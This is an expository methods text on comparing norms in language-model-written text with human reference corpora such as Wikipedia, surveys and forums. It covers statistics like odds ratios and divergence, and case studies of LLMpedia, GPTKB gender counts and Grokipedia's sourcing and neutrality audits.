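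Using several references reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it takes more work and often produces conflicting results. Researchers should choose the references before seeing the results, because choosing afterward can make almost any model look faithful. The references also need to be reasonably independent. Wikipedia's editors rely heavily on newspapers, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Newspapers are no longer purely human-written either. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 that found signs of AI use in roughly 9%.

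### Alternatives to Wikipedia

Surveys can ask people separately what they do, what they think others do and what they approve of, which no encyclopedia does. This makes them the best reference for Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation. But surveys are expensive, and each covers only the questions and places it was funded to cover. The World Bank study of gender roles, for example, had only 30 American respondents and missed people who do not use Facebook. Official statistics on behaviour don't depend on what people are willing to admit, but they can miss informal work, as they did in India.

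Counts of characters in film and television measure the choices scriptwriters make. For scripts written by a model, these counts are a fairer comparison than Wikipedia because the genre is the same, but they do not measure how people actually live, such as who does the cooking in Nairobi.

Forum threads record people reacting to each other's conduct, which surveys and encyclopedias mostly don't. Readers praise, scold and vote, so threads are a good source for injunctive norms. However, the people who post are rarely typical of a whole society, and moderators may have removed the worst offences before a researcher collects the thread. Models may also have written some of the posts made after 2022.

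Several research groups have instead compiled collections of explicitly stated norms, such as the two that Borah and colleagues used. Models are easy to score against these collections, which can cover many countries. But contributors wrote the statements at researchers' request, so the collections tend to contain norms that are easy to think of and to state in a sentence. They also contain little information about how often people follow a norm. Developers may have trained a model on a published collection, so a high score could again reflect memory.

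| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable reference | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How editors usually describe people | Wikipedia articles from before late 2022 | The model has probably trained on them |
| What Wikipedia's editors approve of | Rule pages, talk pages and undone edits | They concern editing, not life outside Wikipedia |
| What people in a society usually do | Official statistics and surveys of behaviour | Gaps in coverage and inaccurate answers |
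| What people approve of or expect from others | Surveys that ask about each separately | Cost, and few countries or questions |
| How fiction portrays a group | Counts of characters in the same genre | They reflect the conventions of fiction |
| What an online community rewards or punishes | Forum threads with votes and replies | Missing deleted posts and possible model text |
| Which everyday rules people can state | Norm collections written for research | No information on how often people follow them |

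## Measuring the difference between model text and reference text

After choosing a reference corpus, the researcher defines the norm as a feature that can be counted. "Editors define women by their husbands" is too vague to count, but "the biography mentions a current or former spouse" works if the researcher decides in advance whether unmarried partners and infobox entries qualify. The researcher then matches the model corpus to the reference corpus, labels every text in both with the same classifier, compares the counts and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

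Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) applied this procedure to research ideas instead of norms in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and asked for a new idea. They could then compare the published paper's idea with the ideas the models produced from the same earlier work.

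### Matching the texts

If the corpora differ in anything besides who wrote them, the count may reflect that difference instead. Field, Park and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* when they compared biographies of women and men. Words such as "footballer" and "league" are typical of men's articles because more of the men are athletes. To control for such differences, they paired each woman with the man whose article had the most similar categories, the labels that editors attach to articles, such as "American short story writers". They gave rare categories more weight than common ones like "Living people" and left out pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

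Earlier studies found that women's biographies were longer than men's on average. In the matched pairs, women's biographies tended to be shorter and to exist in fewer languages. The finding about languages contradicts Wagner and colleagues, who adjusted for profession and decade of birth. The different controls may not explain all of the disagreement, because Wikipedia also changed between the studies.

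Matching can remove part of the difference a researcher wants to measure. For example, matching biographies on whether they have a "Personal life" section would remove part of the difference in spouse mentions, because adding that section may be one of the ways editors follow the habit.

Length needs particular care because a longer text has more chances to mention any given detail. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) examined 1,394 articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok models, and found that their average length fell from about 15,500 words in one version to 6,500 in the next. If every 1,000 words had a 10% chance of mentioning a spouse, about 80% of articles of the older length would mention one, compared with 50% of the newer, with no change in that rate. Cutting all texts to the same length works poorly for biographies, because family details often come near the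 end. Asking the model for articles of the right length works better.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, matched topic, genre and language by having models continue human texts. They used 500 English and 676 Czech texts from many genres, gave the models the first 500 words of each and kept the rest for comparison. Assistants tended to analyse or summarise the text unless told to continue it, and some refused when the instruction was in Czech. The instruction asked for at least 5,000 words, but the rest of each English text was only about 1,500 words long, so a comparison still has to adjust for length. The design is also poorly suited to measuring spouse mentions, because the first 500 words may already mention the husband.

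Differences in how much the two texts have been edited or selected are hard to remove. A Wikipedia biography usually has many editors, while a model's biography is a first draft. Similarly, the human ideas that Chen and colleagues used had passed peer review, but nobody had selected the best of the models' ideas.

### Checking the classifier

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini label each idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed. Two of the researchers checked the model's labels on 150 papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.84 for the gap and 0.81 for the method.

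These figures are high, but they may overstate how well the classifier performs because the researchers had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. The figures do not separate human ideas from model ideas, so they cannot show whether the classifier labelled both equally well. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the nine models compared, so it labelled its own ideas.

### The spouse example in numbers

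The figures in this example are invented. Each corpus contains 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men, and a classifier has recorded which ones mention a spouse.

| Corpus | Women's biographies with a spouse | Men's biographies with a spouse | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 420 | 300 | 1.69 |
| Model | 310 | 290 | 1.10 |

The odds of a mention are the number of biographies with one divided by the number without. The odds ratio compares the two sexes:

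odds ratio = (women with ÷ women without) ÷ (men with ÷ men without)

The odds ratio is (420/580) ÷ (300/700) = 1.69 for the reference text and (310/690) ÷ (290/710) = 1.10 for the model text. A value of 1 would mean no difference between the sexes.

Unlike a ratio of percentages, an odds ratio measures the same gap whether the researcher counts mentions or omissions. The percentages with a spouse, 42 and 30, differ by a factor of 1.4, while the percentages without one, 58 and 70, differ by a factor of 1.21. The odds differ by a factor of 1.69 in both cases.

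Researchers often report the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 0 when there is no difference. Chen and colleagues, for example, reduced each idea to one sentence and found that "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the sentences for two models' ideas and 2.35% of those for people's ideas. The odds ratio is about 22, and its natural logarithm is 3.07.

Dividing the model's odds ratio by the reference's gives 1.10 ÷ 1.69 = 0.65, so the gender difference is weaker in the model's text. If all 4,000 texts are independent, the standard error of the quotient's logarithm is the square root of the sum of 1/n over the eight counts (with and without a spouse, for each sex and corpus). This comes to 0.136 and gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.85 for the quotient. The interval excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the weaker difference. But the interval for the model's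 odds ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.33, so the data do not establish that there is a gender difference in the model's text.

The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2, so the quotient does not mean that the model reproduces 65% of it. The quotient also differs from a measure of compression, which divides the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread in surveys.

### Several texts about one person

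The interval is valid only if the texts are independent, and they aren't if both corpora describe the same people. A woman with a famous marriage, for example, is likely to have her spouse mentioned in both her Wikipedia article and the model's version. In that case, the researcher should resample people rather than texts. A computer draws 1,000 women at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and takes both biographies of each woman every time she is drawn. It does the same for the men, recalculates the quotient, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

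If the mentions in the two corpora had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.54 to 0.79. Ignoring which person each text is about can also make an interval too narrow. If the model had written ten drafts about each of 100 women and 100 men, the drafts about the same person would largely repeat one another, and a formula that treated all 2,000 as independent would greatly overstate the precision.

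### How classifier errors could create the result

Suppose the model mentions spouses as often as the reference does, in 420 women's biographies and 300 men's. The classifier makes no mistakes on the reference, but in the model's text it misses the mention in 110 of the women's biographies and 10 of the men's. It therefore counts 310 and 290 in the model's text, and the whole measured difference between the corpora is classifier error. This could happen if the classifier looked for "husband" and "wife", and the model tended to write "her partner, the director" about women but "his wife" about men.

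If the classifier instead missed 26% of the model's spouse mentions for both sexes, the model's odds ratio would fall only from 1.69 to 1.58. Errors that differ by sex as well as by corpus are therefore more serious. A single accuracy figure can hide them, so people should check a random sample from each of the four groups (women and men in each corpus). In this example, checking 100 of the model's biographies of women would reveal about 11 missed spouses.

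Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, found systematic errors even in strong classifiers. They had models label statements about migrants by the type of solidarity expressed. The best models, including GPT-5, matched human labels about as well as people matched one another. But trends calculated from the models' raw labels exaggerated solidarity based on shared group membership, while compassion dominated in the human labels. Combining several models helped little because they made similar mistakes. Correcting the estimates with a sample of human labels brought them closer to the human trends.

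### Comparing several categories

Many norms involve more than a yes or no. A biography could mention a spouse under "Career", mention one only elsewhere, or not mention one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are. If P and Q are the shares of each category in the two corpora and M is the average of P and Q, then

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

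where Σ means adding up over the categories. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives a helpful interpretation. Someone picks one of the corpora by tossing a coin and draws a text from it. The divergence is how much the text's category reveals, on average, about which corpus it came from. It runs from 0 bits, when the distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no category in common.

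In the invented example, suppose that 12% of the reference biographies of women mention a spouse under "Career", 30% only elsewhere and 58% not at all. For the model, the shares are 3%, 28% and 69%. The divergence is about 0.025 bits, so a single biography would be very weak evidence of whether it came from the model or the reference set. In the study of research ideas, the divergences for the kind of gap ranged from 0.128 to 0.259. The biggest reason was that the models proposed connecting separate lines of work in 47–64% of their ideas, depending on the model, while people did so in 12% of theirs.

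The same divergence value could mean that the model mentions spouses too often or too rarely, so researchers need to report the shares as well.

It also comes out too high in small samples, as *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) shows mathematically for word frequencies. Two random samples from the same source rarely have exactly the same shares, and the formula includes these chance differences in the result. With 1,000 texts per corpus, chance adds an average of about 0.0007 bits for three categories and about 0.036 bits for 100 categories. The latter is more than the difference in the spouse example.

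A permutation test shows whether a divergence exceeds what chance would produce. The researcher pools the 2,000 women's biographies, then thousands of times divides them at random into two groups of 1,000 and recalculates the divergence. If almost none of the random divisions gives a divergence as high as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. For paired texts about the same people, the researcher instead randomly swaps the two texts within each pair. *Unequal Voices* (2025), a study of what models write about queer people and others, used a permutation test on individual topics. It counted a topic as over-represented for a group only if the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 0.0001. The strict threshold makes sense because a study that tests many topics will find some differences by chance.

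### How closely human text matches itself

The noise ceiling is the best agreement a model could reach with a human corpus, given the variation within that corpus. Researchers estimate it by splitting the corpus in half and measuring how well the halves match. *Corpus similarity and homogeneity via word frequency* describes how to do this with word counts, by randomly assigning whole texts to two halves, comparing the halves' word frequencies, and repeating with new halves. Keeping each text whole matters because words tend to recur within a text; a biography that uses "husband" once, for example, will probably use it again.

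In the spouse example, the researcher would repeatedly split the reference biographies of each sex in half and divide one half's odds ratio by the other's. About 95% of the splits would give a quotient between 0.69 and 1.45. The model's 0.65 is just outside this range, even though quotients between halves vary more than those between full corpora.

When the result is a correlation, researchers have to correct for each half being smaller than the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation between two full-sized samples as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and models describe the meaning of concepts, applied the formula to data from about 30 people per concept. Across 1,000 random splits, the estimate for abstract words was 0.924, which implies a correlation of about 0.86 between halves. A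 model that matched the true averages could score higher, up to about 0.96 (the square root of 0.924), because only the human data would contain sampling noise.

Splitting a corpus does not reveal the errors that both halves share, so a high ceiling is no proof that the corpus is accurate.

### Frequency is not approval

An odds ratio, however large, measures only a descriptive norm. People often do things they disapprove of, as in Cialdini and colleagues' study of a littered garage, so researchers studying an injunctive norm need evidence of how people react to the behavior.

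Park and colleagues' system, ValueScope, uses Reddit votes for this purpose. It is based on a 1966 model by the social scientist Jay Jackson, which plots approval against behaviour. For politeness, the horizontal axis would run from very rude to very polite, and the vertical axis would show how much the group approves of each level. The highest point on the curve is the behaviour the group likes best.

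Averaging the real votes at each point on a dimension, such as from very toxic to very supportive, would be misleading because rude and polite comments also differ in subject and timing. Some behaviour is also too rare to judge. For example, comments in r/shittyaskscience, a parody of the science forum r/askscience, are mostly sarcastic, so they offer little evidence of how members react to sincerity. Park and colleagues therefore had Llama 3 rewrite each comment in five ways along one dimension while keeping its content. Filters removed a third of the rewrites.

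Two small models then score the original comment and each rewrite. The first, trained on pairs that GPT-4 had compared, places the comment on the behaviour scale. The second predicts upvotes minus downvotes from the comment, the post's title and the time. It has a separate version for each community. In one illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted votes from 2 to 5. ValueScope attributes the three extra votes to the extra formality.

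The researchers applied this to 13 English-language communities. In the political ones, predicted approval hardly changed between neutral and formal comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. A count of formal and casual comments could not have shown this pattern.

ValueScope needs a community with many votes, and its curves show predicted rather than observed reactions. Given two real comments, the vote model picked the more popular one 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is probably less reliable for rewrites, which differ from the comments it was trained on. People who knew the communities judged 91% of sampled original comments suitable for posting there, but only 71% of the rewrites.

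Votes are also an incomplete record of sanctions. Park and colleagues report that all the communities rely more on reward than on punishment, but they left out deleted comments, which could explain part of that result. An upvote can mean that the voter found a joke funny, not that they expect others to write the same way.

### Testing passages against survey values

The value-resonance method needs no votes. Its classifier reads a passage and a statement of a value, and returns 1 if the passage supports the statement, −1 if it conflicts with it and 0 if it does neither. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, applied it to text from a language model, using statements based on the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. They combined the results for each passage into a position on a scale from traditional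 to secular values:

position = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here *r* is the result for each statement, and *w* is a weight that measures how closely the statement relates to the scale. The weights come from earlier analysis of the survey. The researchers then compared the positions with survey data for eight nationalities.

Survey answers and text passages are not fully comparable. A survey respondent has to say how important God is, while most passages never mention God and get a 0, which looks like a moderate opinion. The wording of the statements also matters, because a passage that calls religion fairly important could conflict with both "God is extremely important" and "God is not important at all".

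A classifier that works well on one kind of text may do worse on another. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, trained a later version on 19,804 pairs of passages and statements. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.97 on test examples from a collection used in training, but 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets. Both tweet scores were still higher than the winning scores in the competition for which the tweets were collected.

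Friedman and colleagues also trained models to extract new statements from a text, so researchers would not depend on the survey's questions. They tried this on interviews in which mothers in India explained why a woman might give her newborn colostrum, the first breast milk, or cow's milk instead. One view from the interviews about cow's milk was that colostrum is "dirty". But a mother who gives this reason may be describing what her neighbours think. The researchers warn against attributing the values the method finds to a text's author.

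The same problem arises with a model's stories, where a character may defend a rule that the plot condemns. On Wikipedia, a researcher could use the classifier to search talk pages for support of the statement "A biography should not define a woman by her husband". Such support would be better evidence of approval than any count of spouses. The researcher would first need to test the classifier on talk pages, because editors there often quote the views they are arguing against.

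## Encyclopedias written by models compared with Wikipedia

Comparisons of model-written biographies with Wikipedia's usually start from a list of people the researcher chose. If a model chooses the subjects and writes a whole encyclopedia, researchers can also see who gets an article. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models do this using only what they had learned in training. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller experiments bring the total to about 1.3 million.

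### How LLMpedia picks its subjects

Each of the three large runs starts from one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and repeats the same steps:

1. The model proposes section headings that suit the subject and writes an article under them, marking links to other possible subjects as Wikipedia's editors do.
2. Software merges different spellings of a name, such as "U.S." and "US".
3. The model decides which of the linked names could support an article. It rejects "engineer" as too generic but accepts "Office of Scientific Research and Development".
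4. Software looks for accepted names that are close in meaning to an existing subject. The model then compares the opening words of the two articles and decides whether they describe the same thing, as with "Deutschland" and "Germany".
5. The remaining names join a queue, and each gets an article in turn.

The gpt-5-mini articles contain about 70 million links, most of them repeats. Merging variant spellings left 2.29 million different names. The model accepted 1.65 million of these, and 1.06 million reached the queue.

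A norm of selection could enter this process through the links or through the model's filter. A person gets an article only if another article links to them. If the model names husbands in women's biographies more often than wives in men's, the links will lead to more husbands than wives, so what the model includes in biographies could also affect who gets one. The filter is closer to an editor's decision about who deserves an article. It rejected 28% of the names for gpt-5-mini, 45% for Llama and 48% for DeepSeek, but the candidates differed and the gpt-5-mini run was much longer, so these figures do not show which model's filter is strictest.

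The models covered very different subjects. Among the first 120,000 from each, only 20,417 appeared in all three lists, which is 7.3% of the distinct subjects across the three lists and about 17% of each model's list. Some of the missing subjects might have turned up later, since two of the runs stopped at about 120,000. However, Saeed and Razniewski cite earlier work in which changing the model altered the results much more than changing the starting subject did. The overlap was also low when they restricted the models to a single topic, such as ancient Babylon.

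Wikipedia had an article on 94% of a sample of the subjects the models shared, compared with 71–72% in separate samples of each model's subjects. The models therefore agree most on subjects that Wikipedia also covers. This may be because all three models learned from Wikipedia, or because the same people and places are prominent everywhere.

### Subjects that Wikipedia lacks

Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects in a random sample of 1,000 articles by gpt-5-mini. The share fell from 92% for subjects two links away from Bush to 51% for those six links away.

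Wikipedia may lack articles on the other 43% of subjects because its editors decided they didn't merit one, never considered them, or covered them inside a longer article. Some of the subjects may not exist. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 vetted websites for the 433 missing subjects and found usable evidence on 311. The other 122 could be obscure, or the model could have made them up.

Wikipedia's notability rules require that independent sources have covered a subject. LLMpedia filters subjects only by the kind of name, so the two encyclopedias would differ even if the model had learned the editors' preferences perfectly. The study also does not examine which Wikipedia subjects the model skipped. That comparison would be more useful for studying selection, because a researcher could check whether the skipped people are more often women or from particular countries.

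### What the accuracy figures mean

Saeed and Razniewski built LLMpedia to measure factual accuracy. Another model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. For the 567 sampled subjects that Wikipedia covered, gpt-4.1-nano classified 68.4% of gpt-5-mini's claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as unverifiable, meaning that the Wikipedia article neither supported nor refuted them. The unverifiable share rose from 14% for subjects two links from Bush to 43% for subjects six links away, while the refuted share stayed at about 1%.

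Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not become less truthful on obscure subjects, and that there is just too little evidence to check its claims. This conclusion is too generous, because the figures don't separate invented facts from true ones that Wikipedia omits. If a model invents a brother for a minor botanist, Wikipedia is unlikely to contradict it, and the claim counts as unverifiable.

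Whether a fact is judged refuted or unverifiable also depends on who checks it. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had three models check machine-written facts against web searches. One model, which used fixed search terms, labelled 19.9% of the facts false, while the other two, which wrote their own searches, labelled fewer than 2% false.

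Accuracy and norms are separate matters, because a biography can be correct in every sentence and still define a woman by her husband. Saeed and Razniewski say that their method does not measure neutrality, omission or how much prominence an article gives to each fact. In one experiment, they told the models to write as a left-leaning, a conservative or a neutral scientific author. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words counted than the conservative ones, which used more words about development. Yet for any one model and topic, the accuracy of the claims that the evidence could settle differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between the three personas.

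The instruction changed the wording much less on uncontroversial topics. The three main topics had 37 statistically significant differences in vocabulary, compared with six for quantum physics and the Japanese comic *One Piece*. A short instruction can therefore change an encyclopedia's slant on contested subjects while barely changing its score on an accuracy test.

LLMpedia is still useful for studying norms because its articles are public and the models wrote them without consulting Wikipedia. A researcher could count the spouses mentioned in the biographies, or use "he" and "she" to estimate how many are about women. Any pattern would show only how one model writes under one set of instructions. It could resemble a descriptive norm, but no group of editors upholds it.

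### Counting women in the GPTKB knowledge bases

GPTKB, an older project from the same research group, has published counts by gender. It uses the same chain of subjects starting from Bush, but collects short facts instead of articles. Each fact has three parts, such as "Nelson Mandela – award – Nobel Peace Prize", and the names in the last position become new subjects. Together the facts form a knowledge base, a database that researchers can search and use for counts.

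*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger one, and the 2026 paper introduces version 2.0. The counts below are of facts that state someone's gender.

| Version | Model that supplied the facts | Subjects | Female | Male | Women per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
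| 1 | GPT-4o mini | 2.9 million | 15,000 | 8,000 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 196,000 | 168,000 | 1.16 |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 34,000 | 70,000 | 0.49 |

For comparison, Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, has about 0.2 women per man. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) take the figure for version 1.5 as a sign that OpenAI had actively reduced gender bias in GPT-4.1.

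But version 1.5 records a gender for only about 22% of the people in it, so the ratio depends on whose gender the model records as well as on whom it includes. Suppose a knowledge base contains 800 men and 200 women. If it records the gender of 60% of the women and 12.5% of the men, it will have 120 entries recorded as female and 100 as male, a ratio of 1.2, even though 80% of the people are men.

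The figures by occupation suggest that something like this happened. Among politicians whose gender is stated in version 1.5, there are 3.12 women for every man. It is hard to believe that GPT-4.1 can name about three times as many female politicians as male ones. Reporting bias could explain the ratio if the model mentions gender mainly when it is unusual for the job. But then the model should also tend to mention the gender of male nurses, and among nurses the ratio is 39.5 women per man. Both figures fit better if the model states gender more often for women, whatever their job. This would resemble editors' habit with the "spouse" entries in Wikipedia's infoboxes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not rule out an effect of post-training.

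Two other counts support the suspicion. Version 1.5 uses both "person" and "human" as categories for people, with 1.31 women per man in "person" and only 0.88 in "human". For the first version, Hu and colleagues also used a program to guess gender from first names, which covers far more people than the stated genders do. The program classified 47% of the names as male and 37% as female, whereas the stated genders include more women than men.

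The count by name is probably the better guide to who is in the first version. It implies that women are about 44% of the people whose names the program could classify, far above their share of Wikipedia's biographies. Some of those people may be invented, though, since an automated web check could not verify 17% of the first version's subjects.

### Why the versions disagree

The three versions used different models, so a change in training or post-training could have reversed the ratio, and without the base models outsiders cannot tell which. The pipeline changed as well:

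- The first version's prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects, while version 2.0's suggested 25 to 50. A shorter list could leave out gender more often.
- Version 2.0 gives the model a one-sentence description of each subject along with the name, which might affect whether it goes on to state a gender.
- Version 2.0 accepts only English names in Latin script as new subjects.
- Version 2.0 is much smaller than version 1.5. If subjects close to the starting point tend to be more famous, and more of the famous ones are men, a shorter run will find fewer women.

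Duplicate entries are a less likely cause. Version 1.5 sometimes lists one person under several names, a problem version 2.0 was designed to prevent. But Ghosh and colleagues estimate that known aliases inflate the number of subjects by at least 2%, and duplication on that scale could not raise a ratio from 0.49 to 1.16.

Chance also affects individual entries. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs, the model gave about 21 facts each time. Those runs produced 79 different facts in total, and each fact appeared in about 14 of them on average. Chance may therefore partly determine whether one person's entry states a gender, although this effect should average out over hundreds of thousands of people.

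Researchers could narrow down the causes by running both models through the same pipeline. A simpler test would use only version 1.5, which records how many steps each subject is from Bush. If the ratio in version 1.5 is also lower among the subjects nearest Bush, the smaller size of version 2.0 would explain part of the reversal. The 2026 paper reports neither test nor the number of people in version 2.0, so its counts of 34,000 and 70,000 may be as incomplete as the earlier ones.

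Both figures, 1.16 and 0.49, depend on the prompt, the filter and the length of the run. Until someone separates these causes, neither figure can be taken as "the model's norm" about women. A researcher who had seen only one version could have drawn a confident conclusion in either direction, depending on which version it was.

The results for nationality are more consistent across versions, with far more Americans than Chinese people in each. The first version lists 119,000 people as American and 3,000 as Chinese. In version 1.5, Americans account for 31.5% of nationalities and Chinese people for about 1%. For version 2.0, Hu and colleagues report 86,000 entries for the USA and 1,000 for China. The rule about English names could have widened the gap in version 2.0, but the earlier versions also have a large gap without that rule. All three versions used English prompts and OpenAI models,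 so the finding may not hold for a Chinese model or for prompts in Chinese.

When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, it answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones, but version 1.5 has 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one. ChatGPT also said that it would know more men than women. The researchers marked this as false because version 1.5 has 1.16 women for every man, but gender is missing for 78% of the people, so ChatGPT may well have been right.

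The knowledge bases could also be used to test the spouse habit. If one person's entry names a spouse, the spouse's entry should name that person too, but in version 1.5 only 16% of the marriages appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues did not divide the one-sided entries by gender, but a researcher could check whether they more often belong to wives than to husbands. The study would need to allow for errors, because when Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 marriages, it gave the right name only 9% of the time and mostly invented one.

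### How much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia

Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, is the best-known encyclopedia written by a model. xAI has not published its method, so researchers have had to infer it from the articles.

At launch, Grokipedia's choice of subjects depended mainly on what Wikipedia's editors had written about and what its readers looked up. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that nearly all the entries had the same title as a Wikipedia page. Holding the number of references and recent edits constant, they estimated that a Wikipedia page's probability of inclusion was 0.005 if it had few views and 0.83 if it had the most.

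Much of Grokipedia's text also came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 99.8% of its articles within days of the launch, and 56% of them carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers split each article into short passages and scored how similar these were in meaning to the Wikipedia version, with 1 meaning identical. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and those without it 0.77. Triedman also works part-time for a branch of Wikimedia, but this study was not part of that job.

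Grokipedia articles without the notice could still contain text copied from Wikipedia. One such article, on an Indian power station, repeated passages of Wikipedia's article word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Controversial subjects were the main exception. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Hadad and colleagues similarly found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references or recent disputes between editors. In their comparison of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, Grok mostly kept the network of people and events and changed the evaluative language around it.

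Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) write in *Epistemic Substitution* that recent versions of Grokipedia appear to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text. They also describe a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human editing. Wikipedia may therefore be changing in response to Grokipedia, which is another reason to use an older copy of Wikipedia as the reference.

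### What Grokipedia cites

Citations show which sources an encyclopedia treats as authorities. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources they have often argued over, with a verdict on each. This gives a written injunctive norm to compare with practice. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that sources the editors consider generally reliable made up 12.7% of citations on Wikipedia and 7.7% on Grokipedia, while sources they consider generally unreliable made up 2.9% on Wikipedia and 5.4% on Grokipedia. Among Grokipedia articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia.

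These figures measure how far Grokipedia departs from rules set by Wikipedia's editors, which it never committed to following. A separate set of reliability scores, compiled from expert ratings of news sites, gave a similar result, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to sites in the upper range. Most citations in both encyclopedias are to sources that are on neither list.

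The evidence on academic sources is mixed. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most, compared with two for Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified almost 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles from September 2026. They found that Grokipedia had a smaller share of citations to academic and news sources than Wikipedia, and a larger share to user-generated content and publications from think tanks and campaign groups. The two studies differ in date, in the articles they cover and in what they count. Some academic sites can also be among the most cited even when academic work makes up a small share of all citations.

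Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the citations include 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users had shared. One supports a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, and the conversation begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. An apparent editorial choice by the model can therefore originate in a user's hostile question.

### Four models as judges of neutrality

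The July 2026 audit *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* examined whether the two encyclopedias treat politicians evenly. It covered 1,394 people who served in government between 2016 and 2023 and have an article in both. Four models (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated every article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party on nine aspects of ideology, such as economic policy and equality for LGBT people.

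On average, the judges found bias in 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 30% of the Wikipedia ones, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's ratings rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right a party was on economic policy, and fell by about 0.1 for each standard deviation of support for LGBT equality. Wikipedia's ratings rose by 0.08 with support for LGBT equality and showed no significant link with economic policy.

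The judges differed widely in strictness. Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and exact agreement among the judges was only 24%. The share of articles rated biased therefore depends as much on the choice of judges as on the encyclopedias. The ranking is more dependable, because all four judges found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Even Grok did, although its average distance from neutral was only 0.42 for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia.

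Agreement between judges does not rule out a bias they share. Earlier tests have found that most leading models lean left of centre, as the audit notes. Comparing two articles about the same politician removes a judge's general attitude to that person, since it should affect both ratings equally. But the comparison would not correct for judges that detect flattery of right-wing politicians more readily than flattery of left-wing ones, and their ratings would then exaggerate Grokipedia's tilt.

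The judges may also favour Wikipedia's style. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own policy does. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition had little effect. But the judges have probably all trained on Wikipedia and may have learned from it what a neutral encyclopedia sounds like, and removing the definition would not change that.

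Nobody has checked the ratings against those of human readers, and such a check would need readers with a range of political views. For now, the audit is reasonable evidence that Grokipedia's treatment of politicians depends more on their ideology than Wikipedia's does, but it is weak evidence of how biased either encyclopedia is.

### Why retrieved text spoils the test

If Grok is given a Wikipedia article while writing, it can reproduce that article's patterns without having learned them in training. For example, if Grokipedia's biographies mentioned husbands more often than wives, Wikipedia's editors might have introduced that imbalance and Grok might only have kept it.

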